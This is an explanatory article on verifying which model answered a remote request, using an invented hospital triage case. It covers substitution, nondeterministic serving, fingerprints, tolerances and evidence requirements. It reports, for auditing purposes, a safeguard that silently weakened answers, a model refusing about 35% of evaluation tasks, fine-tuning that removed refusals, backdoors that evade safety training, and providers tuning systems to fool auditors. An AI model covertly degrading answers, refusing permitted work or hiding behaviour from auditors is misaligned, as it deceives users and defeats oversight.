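# Model attribution for remote machine-learning services: verifying which model answered, and the limits of that evidence in safety-critical use

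## Remote models and the question of which one answered

Model attribution means establishing which model produced an answer a user received from a remote service. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to data by a training procedure. Few organisations run the largest models themselves. Users instead send requests over the internet to a provider, which runs a model on its own machines and returns an answer. The answer may be text from a language model, or a label or score from an ordinary predictive model such as an image classifier. The provider states which model it is serving, called the claimed model, and the user usually has only the provider's word for it.

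In much everyday use, nobody minds which model answers a remote query. It matters when someone has tested one particular model and relies on the result. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula et al., 2026) names healthcare diagnostics, fraud detection and insurance claims as fields where this happens. A certificate of quality or fairness covers only the model the certifier examined, not a different one that answers in its place.

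### One request, there and back

The following example is invented, and later sections reuse it. A hospital sends chest X-ray images and the referring doctor's notes to a remote triage model. The model returns an urgency score with a few sentences of explanation, and radiologists read the urgent cases first. Before signing the contract, the hospital tested one version, 4.1, on its own past cases. Eight months later, a patient with a collapsed lung gets a low score, waits overnight and is harmed. The response in the hospital's log contains the name "triage-4.1". The investigators want to know whether version 4.1 produced that score.

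The request began in the hospital's software, which combined the image, the notes and a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request) and sent them to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider offers a model. That address may belong to the provider or to an intermediary, such as a reseller or a gateway that passes requests on to several providers. Once a request reaches an intermediary, the hospital can no longer see which model is chosen. *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing such relays, describes the relay as controlling which upstream endpoint serves each request.

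At the provider, an interface layer checks the caller's account, enforces usage limits and records usage for billing. A router picks a group of servers. To keep the processors busy, the serving software there combines the request with other customers' requests and runs the model on the whole batch. A decoding step turns the model's numerical output into text. Filters may inspect the request or the draft answer and block either one. An answer that isn't blocked returns to the caller along the same path.

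Everything on the path that shaped the answer makes up the served system: weights, numerical precision, decoding settings, system prompt, router and filters. The parts other than the weights can matter a great deal. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, had one medical model sort images of colorectal tissue into nine types and varied only the form of answer that the prompt requested. Asking for probabilities over all nine types, where the other prompt asked for a ranked top three, cut accuracy by 14.8 percentage points on one image set and by 13.4 on a set from another clinical centre. They traced the loss to a single sentence in the prompt, which forbade commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. The weights never changed. So the investigators could confirm that version 4.1's weights ran that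 night and still be looking at a system that the hospital had never assessed. (How much may change before it makes sense to speak of a different model is a separate question.)

### How a model produces an answer

A model's weights are the numbers fitted during training, and a large language model has many billions of them. An input passes through layers of arithmetic that combine it with the weights, and each intermediate value is called an activation. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per class. The same image and weights give the same scores, apart from rounding differences.

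Language models add an element of chance. The software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This is the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from it, appends that token to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

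p(i) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

If a vocabulary has only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the first token has probability 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability, about −0.31 for the first token at temperature 1.

A single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. A model can return different text when given the same prompt twice, and its text can match another model's. A classifier's scores vary less, but two versions of a classifier will agree on most easy images.

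Numerical precision further complicates attribution. Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8, but quantization slightly alters the next-token distribution. Even without deliberate quantization, rounding can change an answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a fault in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) in which some operations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. The operations produced different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes that token was dropped from consideration altogether.

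Proposals for checking a provider's claim often use two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. If a provider publishes the hash of version 4.1's weights at the time of the hospital's assessment, any other weights it later presents as version 4.1 will not match that hash. A value that fixes data in this way is called a commitment. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since.

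Neither a hash nor a signature alone shows which model produced an answer. A hash identifies a stored file, but a different file may have produced the answer. A provider can also validly sign a false statement. Most of the technical difficulty in model attribution is in showing that the committed weights produced a particular answer.

### What the user sees and what only the provider sees

The hospital can see its own request, the answer, the delay and the bill. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of 120 security studies of hosted language models, describes the interface as the customer's only view of what the provider served. Providers differ in how much they reveal. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven providers in March 2025. Seven returned log-probabilities for at least one token per position, with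 OpenAI and DeepSeek giving the top 20. Amazon's Bedrock, Nebius AI, Mistral and Anthropic gave none. Those settings may well have changed since, and there is some pressure to reveal less. After researchers showed that they could reconstruct a model's full output scores by biasing individual tokens through the interface, several large providers removed or restricted the feature.

Ordinary predictive services often return less. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) documents a typical interface for sorting scanned pages: the caller uploads an image with a version string such as "v5.3" and gets the three most likely classes back. *DR-LabStack* (2026), a clinician-facing system that predicts diabetic eye disease, returned only a 0 or 1 to every successful request in its tests. One of its models needs a scaler, which adjusts inputs to the range the classifier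 expects. The tests also showed that when the scaler file was missing, the loader quietly returned the classifier without it. A clinician who saw only the 0 or 1 would be unlikely to notice that the scaler was missing.

Many interfaces also attach labels to an answer, but these are less informative than they look. The model name in the hospital's log is a string that the provider's software wrote there. Some services add a "system fingerprint", a short code for the configuration behind the endpoint. Microsoft recommends that customers use it to monitor backend changes, and warns in the same passage that repeated identical requests may not return identical results. According to the *fingerprint* documentation for vLLM, an open-source serving program, the code by default includes the first eight characters of a hash over the server's configuration, covering the model's identity and its quantization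 settings. The operator can replace the code with any text or leave it out. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported in *AI model fingerprints are not unique* that four calls to one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo returned two different fingerprints, and that the undated name returned the same two. Such labels can help a customer notice that an honest operator has changed something, but they give no protection against an operator who wants to hide a change.

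The weights, the activations, the router's decision and the precision in use stay on the provider's side. If the hospital had the weights, it could rerun the patient's image and compare scores, but providers treat weights as trade secrets because training them is expensive. Sanjaya and colleagues cite a cost of $40 million for GPT-4. Running the model in an environment that the customer controls or audits solves part of this problem, and Zhou and colleagues note that healthcare, finance and government customers commonly do so. The invented hospital had no such arrangement, and users of ordinary public endpoints don't have one either.

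### Why another model may have answered

Model substitution means answering a request with a model other than the claimed one, deliberately or by accident. The obvious motive for doing it deliberately is to save money. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider charging for Llama-3.1-405B, an openly released model with 405 billion weights, can save memory and computing time by serving the 70-billion version or a quantized copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) models a dishonest endpoint that substitutes only some of the time, sending each request to a cheaper model with probability ρ and to the claimed model otherwise. When ρ is small, the provider still saves money, but the substitution is hard to detect because most answers come from the claimed model.

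Load balancing can have the same effect with no intent to cheat, when a provider diverts requests from an overloaded variant to a less busy one. A provider can also update a model by putting new weights behind an old name. If the customer has not pinned a version, or the provider does not honour the pin, the customer then gets a model that nobody at the hospital has tested.

Faults can also change which system answers, and the best record of this comes from a provider's own account. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began misrouting some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window (maximum input). At first, this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server was likely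 to stay there for follow-up requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it denies ever reducing model quality because of demand or server load. Its postmortem describes wrongly configured servers and does not mention a differently named model, so the fault changed the served system but perhaps not the weights. This still matters for the hospital because the provider took about a month to find and fix the fault, and during that time it could have told a customer in good faith that everything was normal.

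Some switches are made openly, even at the customer's request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that safety classifiers on its current models can decline a request, and that the customer can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes a setting that makes the interface retry automatically. Even a disclosed switch can be hard to spot afterwards. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators running a test of long tasks found that Claude Fable 5 had refused about 35% of them and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch was recorded in a separate log event, not in the response, so a hospital that archived only responses would have no record of it.

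Resellers add a party with its own incentives. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", and found that model substitution was widespread among the endpoints it examined. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) allow that substitution may result from gateway misconfiguration as well as cost control or misrepresentation. They exclude changes to temperature and other decoding settings from their audit, reasoning that a gateway that bills by the token makes no extra profit from them. That exclusion is sensible for a dispute about money, but the hospital has to care about any change that could have affected the score.

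### What attribution has to establish

Suppose the hospital sent request *x* at a known time and received answer *y*, and the provider claims to have used model *M*. Here *M* means one particular set of weights, not a product name. Attributing *y* to *M* means showing that *M* produced *y* in response to *x*, using evidence that someone other than the provider can assess. If *M* did not produce *y*, full attribution also identifies the model that did.

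The claim that an endpoint generally serves *M* is weaker than the claim that *M* produced a particular answer. Many audits test the weaker claim, because they can send an endpoint hundreds of new requests and look for patterns in the responses. But if a provider substitutes another model on two requests in a hundred, an auditor who knows that rate exactly still cannot tell whether the patient's request was one of them. Evidence for or against the weaker claim can help a hospital avoid a bad supplier, but it gives at best a probability that *M* produced any one past answer.

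Attribution in this sense is also narrower than determining who is to blame. *SoK* (2021), a systematization of research on machine-learning governance, uses "attribution" for the process of determining which party is accountable for a failure. Investigators need to know which model answered, but they also need to know, for example, whether version 4.1's answer was bad or a radiologist misused it.

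"Attribution" has several other uses in machine learning. One line of research tries to trace a text or recording of unknown origin to the model that generated it. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) discusses a robocall from January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice. Outside analysts traced it to the company ElevenLabs, which said it could not comment on specific incidents. The paper combines such cases with theoretical impossibility results and concludes that, beyond a certain point, developers cannot rely on tracing outputs after the fact. Those results do not apply directly to the hospital, because it knows its provider, has the original request and can demand records or proofs from the provider.

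Watermarking places a hidden statistical signal in generated text so that a provider can recognise its own output later. Under the standard set by *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), text should be traceable to a provider only if it appears in a ledger of everything the provider's model has generated. A watermark therefore identifies the provider, which the hospital already knows. Cai and colleagues observe that several models behind one service may share the same watermark. Ownership fingerprints, which developers use to show that a model or output descends from theirs, may also fail to distinguish two versions of a model, since both can share an ancestor. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) contrasts these fingerprints with service records that preserve the model version used for a request. Such records are much closer to what the investigators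 want, provided they have some reason to believe them.

Training-data attribution concerns how a model came to behave as it does. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) frames it as a counterfactual question about how the model's behaviour would have differed if its developers had trained it on a different subset of the data. Such an analysis might show that version 4.1 was trained on few examples of collapsed lungs, but it presupposes that the investigators know they are dealing with version 4.1.

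"Model attribution" can also mean an explanation of a single prediction, as it does in *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024). *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines an explanation by attribution as a function that takes a model and an input and returns the features, training samples or parameters that contributed most to the prediction. For the patient's X-ray, the explanation could be a heat map of the regions that lowered the urgency score. Anyone computing the map has to choose which model to use, and a map made with version 4.1 does not explain the patient's score if another model produced that score.

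## When two served models count as the same

Whether version 4.1 produced the patient's score depends partly on what counts as version 4.1. If the provider had compressed the weights that spring or added a line to the system prompt, its engineers might still call the result 4.1 and the hospital might object, both sincerely. They could appeal to at least three standards of sameness, and whether an ordinary change results in a different model depends on which standard they use.

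### Equal weights, equal functions, close distributions

The easiest standard to apply is identical weights, meaning that two models are the same if their weight files have equal hashes. Anyone who holds both files can check this, and the result is unambiguous. The standard is too strict because saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with all their connections, also changes the hash, even though the model still computes the same thing. The standard is also too lax because the hash doesn't cover the rest of the served system.

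Identical function is closer to what a hospital cares about. Under this standard, two models are the same if they give equal outputs on every input, even if their weights differ. Testing alone cannot establish this, because there are too many possible inputs. Even an 8-by-8-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible versions. Honest providers also routinely fail this standard, because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a model's output.

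The remaining option is to allow some difference. Zhou and colleagues do so in their definition of service integrity, which requires that

∀*x* ∈ 𝒳 : *D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

Here *M*\* is the model the customer contracted for, and *S* is the function that serves requests. The workload 𝒳 is the set of requests that the promise covers, and ∀*x* means that the condition must hold for every one of them. *S*(*x*) and *M*\*(*x*) are probability distributions over complete generated sequences at the published decoding settings, including any reasoning tokens hidden from the customer. The parties' contract specifies *D*, a measure of distance between distributions. The tolerance ε is the largest distance the parties accept. It allows for benign variation from batching, hardware and kernels, which are the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip.

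Zhou and colleagues leave the choice of *D* open. One common choice is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same output. If version 4.1 calls a certain X-ray urgent 90% of the time and the served system does so 70% of the time, the distance on that X-ray is at least 0.2. Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer who sees one answer per request can't observe this distance.

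### Why honest providers fail an exact match

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round after each operation. The order of an addition can therefore change its result. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example with the three numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

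In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰ again, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0. If the large numbers cancel first, the result is 0.1. At lower precision, the order can matter for much smaller numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Chips often keep running totals at higher precision and round later, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

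The order of addition changes because serving software adapts to its load. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a chip that must add four numbers, *a* to *d*, for one request. If that request is alone, the chip splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If three other requests arrive with it, each processor handles whole requests and adds from left to right, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. The last digits of a result therefore depend on how many other requests the service is handling. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which names this varying load as the main reason nearly all language-model endpoints give inconsistent results and rejects the more popular explanation that parallel processes finish in an unpredictable order.

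Other parts of a server can have similar effects. *Vosti* (2026) points to the scheduler and the cache of earlier computations, which determine a kernel's inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few specialised sub-networks, which have limited capacity. *DiFR* (2025) notes that other customers' tokens can then affect which sub-networks a token reaches, and such a difference is much larger than a rounding error.

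Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how much load alone can change what a user receives. They gave 1,319 grade-school maths problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of load, with the temperature at zero and the weights, software and chips fixed. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B the counts were 484 and 16. Qwen's accuracy still stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would miss that a user with one of those 33 problems could get a different answer because the server was busy.

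### What deterministic serving costs

Providers could remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on them in the open-source serving program SGLang. But such kernels have been slow. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, they raised the time for a single generation step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, and across the group's experiments the kernels cut throughput by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of eleven needed a deterministic result, the whole batch had to use the slow kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

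Newer designs keep most of the fast kernels. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun processes each prompt alone and then pads every generation batch to the same size, so the chip always runs the same shape of work. That cut the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels already give consistent results, and that outputs vary because the engine chooses among kernels according to the batch. Their system analyses the selection code, finds the few values through which the batch influences the choice, and freezes them. Six frozen values were enough for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Latency per output token was 1.04–1.17 times that of the standard engines, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. The system's figures assume frozen values tuned to the actual traffic. With values tuned to a different kind of workload, one configuration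 took 4.17 times as long as with the right ones.

So cost is a weaker excuse than it was a year earlier, at least for the open models and Nvidia chips in these tests. But the guarantee is narrower than "deterministic" suggests. Xin and colleagues guarantee matching outputs only within one deployment, with the same model, engine build, chips and frozen values. Zhao and colleagues also exclude changes of hardware, kernel version or numerical format. Commercial services often mix several kinds of chip and software, so a provider that wanted an auditor to rerun a request and compare the results bit for bit would have to record which deployment handled it. That method is covered under "Records of internal computation and re-execution".

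### Copies, prompts, routers and fallbacks

A quantized copy has different weights and computes a different function, so it fails both exact standards. Under the tolerance, Zhou and colleagues count it as a violation only if quantization moved the outputs by more than ε. This seems right in principle, but the distance should be measured on the hospital's own images. An 8-bit version 4.1 could show only a small loss on general benchmarks and still no longer recognise faint signs of a collapsed lung.

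Light fine-tuning, meaning a little further training on a small dataset, may barely change most answers but can still make a model less safe. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten harmful training examples, at a cost of under $0.20, were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with requests it had been trained to refuse. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened its safety behaviour. Providers also retrain models without renaming them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how a training update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, but the model kept its name throughout, so people who had evaluated it days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

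A model with the same weights but a different system prompt passes the hash test. Whether it falls within the tolerance depends on what the contract includes in *M*\*. If *M*\* means the weights plus the prompt that the hospital tested, then any line the provider later adds to the prompt counts as a change to be measured. The medical vision model of Sinhal and colleagues shows how much a single sentence can matter. If *M*\* means the weights alone, and the provider can change anything around them, the contract covers much less than the hospital evaluated.

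When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model had a safeguard that weakened some answers without telling the user, as Fortune (2026) reported. A user could therefore have received a deliberately weakened answer from an endpoint whose model name was accurate. The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic apologised and, according to WinBuzzer (2026), began to hand such requests visibly to Claude Opus 4.8.

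A router that sends some requests to another model raises a different difficulty. Suppose it picks requests at random and sends a share ρ of them to a model *N*. The endpoint's distribution is then a mixture, and its total variation distance from the claimed model is

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) = ρ · *D*(*N*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ρ.

When ρ is 2%, the distance cannot exceed 0.02, however bad *N* is. The router therefore counts as the same model under any tolerance of 0.02 or more, even though a patient whose X-ray was among the 2% got an answer entirely from *N*.

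Safety fallbacks are triggered by a request's content instead of at random, and providers document them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated classifiers that detect signs of suspicious cyber activity and route high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that legitimate work would sometimes trigger it. The API request logs show which model responded. When OpenAI wrote the page, the checks worked mostly at the account level, so two customers who sent the same request could get answers from different models.

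Anthropic's fallback can split a single answer between two models. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a classifier stops a streamed response partway through, the second model continues from the text already sent, and a marker records the handover. The message header has already named the model the customer requested, so software that reads only the header will record the wrong model for the rest of the answer. The service may then send later turns of the conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns carry no handover marker because they involve no refusal, but each response still names the model that served it. In Anthropic's chat products, the classifiers also check files and search results, so material the user did not write can cause a switch, according to Anthropic.

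An openly labelled fallback is arguably not a substitution if the hospital bought one model with the other as a backup, since the service did what it promised. But if the hospital tested only the first model, it has no evidence about the backup, and the label only shows that an untested model answered. If different models produced different parts of an answer, investigators would need to attribute each part separately.

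### One alias over twelve days

An alias is a model name that a provider or gateway can point at different systems over time. In June 2026, one researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests using the model name "gemini-3.1-pro-preview", both through the gateway OpenRouter and directly to Google. The system prompt urged the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven language-model graders judged that the system behind OpenRouter complied with 57% of the requests and the one behind Google's own interface with 12%.

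The researcher then tested the OpenRouter route five times over twelve days, using the same 100 requests. The route returned the same dated version label each time, which a careful evaluator might treat as fixed. The compliance rate, counted from a tag in the model's replies, was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and finally 19%. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since the 95% interval around the initial 57% ran from 47% to 66%.

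The researcher noted that the test covered only one alias, one gateway and 100 prompts, with one sample per prompt on each date, at temperature 1. Individual results were noisy, with 36 of the 100 decisions flipping between the first two runs, although the total stayed at 57. OpenRouter itself supplied the version label, and outsiders could not see what it passed on to Google. The change may have come from different weights, a hidden instruction or something else in the serving path. The experiment is good evidence that a dated name can fail to keep safety behaviour constant, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens.

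Ristea and Mavroudis looked for instability on a larger scale, using the system fingerprints that OpenAI attaches to some responses. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 observations for six model names by repeating one fixed prompt from one account at temperature zero. They received between 37 and 223 different fingerprints for each name, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name. Dated versions also varied, with 163 fingerprints for one version of GPT-4.1. The fingerprint therefore cannot serve as a stable identifier. However, OpenAI doesn't publicly document exactly what it covers, and a new value might reflect a trivial change in infrastructure, so these counts don't establish that the models behaved in 223 different ways.

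### Tying results to artifacts

Ristea and Mavroudis propose attaching evaluation results to something a later party can verify, instead of to a name. They borrow the idea from software security, where an audit of a program can cite its hash. In their terms, a *resolution* maps an identifier to a system configuration, which includes weights, prompts, filters, serving code and hardware. The identifier is *stable* over a context, such as a year or a region, if it maps to the same configuration throughout. A safety claim is *bound* if its identifier is stable over the context in which people will rely on the claim.

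The hospital's assessment could fail in two ways. It may have been wrong about the system it examined, or it may have been right, but the hospital can no longer tell whether the same system is answering today. For the second problem, Ristea and Mavroudis consider signed hardware reports on the loaded configuration, and outside tests that compare an endpoint's behaviour with a stored record. Hardware reports need the provider's cooperation, while behavioural tests give only a degree of confidence.

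The proposal would improve on names even if providers adopted only part of it, but someone would still have to decide which changes cancel the hospital's assessment. Ristea and Mavroudis call an identifier unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, and a hash doesn't show whether a difference is material. A routine update to the serving code changes the hash of a configuration just as new weights do.

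### Choosing ε

If ε is small, honest providers fail. At temperature zero, no value of ε is useful if the condition of Zhou and colleagues is applied literally to individual runs. Suppose the scores of two candidate tokens differ by 0.001, and a change in batch size reverses their order. At temperature 1, the first token's probability moves from 0.50025 to 0.49975, a distance of 0.0005. At temperature zero, the output switches from one token to the other, and the distance is 1, the maximum. An ε large enough to allow this on every input would allow any model to pass.

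Averaging the distance over many requests would keep a few near-ties from failing an honest provider, but it would also hide rare failures. Suppose one X-ray in 500 shows a collapsed lung. Version 4.1 marks such images urgent 95% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 40% of the time, while the two behave identically on everything else. The distance on the collapsed-lung images is 0.55, but the average over all images is only 0.0011. In the experiment by Xin and colleagues, load alone changed 33 of 1,319 final answers, or 2.5%. Those were answers to maths problems, and a classifier's scores would probably vary less. Still, if benign variation in the triage service were close to that size, a tolerance wide enough to accept the honest provider would easily accept the dangerous substitute too.

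The same arithmetic applies to the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. If it altered 0.03% of traffic, the average distance could not exceed 0.0003, even if every altered answer was useless. Backdoors can be even harder to detect. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may measure a distance of practically zero. Zhou and colleagues note that a backdoor can survive standard safety training.

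Setting different tolerances for different groups of inputs would help. The hospital could let the wording of explanations vary but require close agreement on the scores of images that show a collapsed lung. It would have to collect those images deliberately, since a random 1,000 X-rays would contain about two of them, and it can do this only for dangers it has already thought of. Deterministic serving would also help, because it removes benign variation within a fixed deployment, so any mismatch there would be suspicious.

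When a provider uses several deployments, an auditor can set the tolerance by measuring how much legitimate configurations differ from one another (see "Statistical tests on the returned answers"). The parties must first agree on which configurations are legitimate. If their list includes an 8-bit copy of version 4.1, the tolerance will be wide enough to let that copy pass, even if the hospital never tested it.

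## What accountability requires in safety-critical use

Even if the hospital and the provider agree on which configurations count as version 4.1, the provider may see no reason to prove which one answered. The case for demanding proof is a short argument:

1. Someone assesses a model and finds it good enough for a particular use.
2. The assessment holds only for that model.
3. People rely on the model's answers where a wrong one could injure someone.
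4. Someone must therefore be able to show that the assessed model produced those answers.

### Testing the argument

The usefulness of proving which model answered depends on how well that model was assessed. Suppose the hospital tested version 4.1 on 200 random past X-rays. At the rate assumed earlier, one collapsed lung per 500 X-rays, there is about a two in three chance that none of the 200 showed a collapsed lung. Investigators could then prove that version 4.1 scored the patient's image and still not know whether the hospital should have trusted that version.

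An assessment can apply to more than one model if it covers later changes in advance. Under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, high-risk systems go through a conformity assessment, which checks them against the law's requirements. The Act defines a "substantial modification", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, as a change that this assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the provider had planned for a version 4.2 and the assessment covered the plan, version 4.2 would not be a substantial modification. So the hospital needs to know whether the assessment covered the system that answered. The hospital's own test probably covers fewer systems than the conformity assessment, since the hospital tried only version 4.1.

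The hospital needs to know which model answered even if it counts the collapsed lungs that the service misses, because detecting a substitution from that count can take too long. Suppose the hospital sends 100 X-rays a day, and a collapsed lung turns up about every five days. On the figures used earlier, version 4.1 misses 5% of them and the cheaper substitute misses 60%. If the provider switched completely, the substitute would miss about three of the next five, which version 4.1 would do only about 0.1% of the time. The hospital would notice, but only after about 25 days and three missed patients. If the provider sent only 2% of requests to the substitute, the overall miss rate would rise from 5% to 6.1%. With about 73 collapsed lungs a year, the hospital would need decades of data to detect that increase.

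How much the score matters depends on the hospital's routine. If radiologists read every image within an hour, a wrong score would change little, but in the example it made the patient wait overnight. *Article 26* of the AI Act, published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them. This is a safeguard for many uses, but radiologists can't correct a wrong score before they open the image.

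The conclusion of the argument is also too broad, because holding a company responsible for its service doesn't always require attribution. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. They did so even though, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. A contract could similarly make the triage provider pay for any missed collapsed lung, whichever model answered. (The view that contracts and audits suffice comes up again under "Whether partial guarantees are enough".)

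Attribution matters more for choosing a remedy. If version 4.1 gave the low score, every hospital that uses it may have the same problem. If the request went to another model by mistake, version 4.1 may be fine, and the provider needs to fix its router and find the other patients whose requests were misrouted.

### Whether the model caused the harm

Knowing which model answered doesn't show that the model caused the harm. The investigators have to compare what happened with what would have happened if version 4.1 had scored the image.

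Suppose an audit establishes that the provider sends 2% of requests to the substitute. Among patients whose collapsed lungs the service missed, the share scored by the substitute is

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20.

That is ten times the substitute's share of all requests, but version 4.1 would still account for four missed patients in five.

Now suppose evidence about this particular request shows that the substitute answered. Version 4.1 misses 5% of collapsed lungs and the substitute misses 60%, so version 4.1 would have missed at most one in twelve of the images that the substitute missed, and the substitution very probably changed the score. If the provider has kept version 4.1, the investigators can run it several times on the patient's image instead of relying on these averages. If it also gives low scores, the provider broke its promise, but the breach probably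 made no difference.

Evidence that the score changed does not establish that the change caused an injury. The investigators would also need medical evidence that an earlier reading would have helped, and information about how the staff used the score. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many consequential failures come from breakdowns in things like role clarity, delegation and oversight. At the hospital, the night radiologist might have assumed that the day team was checking low-scored images, and no record of the model would show that.

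This objection limits what attribution can achieve, but attribution is still necessary. If the investigators wrongly assume that version 4.1 answered, they may spend months looking for a flaw in the wrong model, or blame a radiologist for trusting a score that nobody had reason to doubt.

### Seven requirements for the evidence

The hospital's situation leads to seven requirements. Few methods meet all of them, and later sections take up how each method does.

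1. The evidence has to concern the individual answer. Even an accurate substitution rate left the investigators above with a one-in-five chance that the substitute was involved. They also need evidence to exist for every answer, since nobody knows in advance which patient will come to harm.

2. It has to bind together the input, the output, the time and the configuration. Otherwise the provider could present a genuine record of version 4.1 scoring some other image. Hashes can tie a record to the image, the doctor's notes and the system prompt without putting patient data in the record. A short note needs a random value mixed in before hashing, because someone could otherwise guess likely notes and compare the hashes. The hospital must keep the originals, as nobody can recover an image from its hash. It can also put a fresh random number in each request, so that a record containing that number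 cannot predate the request.

3. An outsider has to be able to check it. A court's expert or a regulator may have neither the weights nor access to the provider's servers, and the provider has a legitimate interest in keeping its weights secret. If only the provider can interpret the record, the expert is back to taking the provider's word. The check also shouldn't expose the patient's image to anyone who has no need to see it.

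4. The provider must be unable to deny or rewrite the evidence later. A log entry on the provider's own server fails here because its staff can edit it. A digital signature makes it hard for the provider to disown a record, and a copy that the hospital saved that night would expose any later replacement.

5. The evidence has to withstand a provider that tries to cheat. A signed record can be false from the start, so a provider could meet the previous requirement without meeting this one. A provider with no history of dishonesty may still be tempted after an injury, when it has liability to avoid. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that changes its system and tunes the new configuration to give the old answers on the questions an auditor is likely to ask. An auditor might then fail to notice the change even with unlimited queries. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms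 for governing AI systems while they run and found that fifteen already had commercial technology in production. But he found that this readiness holds only when the organisation running the model cooperates, and that no mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state in that position. A triage company is a much weaker opponent than a state, though it does control the machines that produce the evidence.

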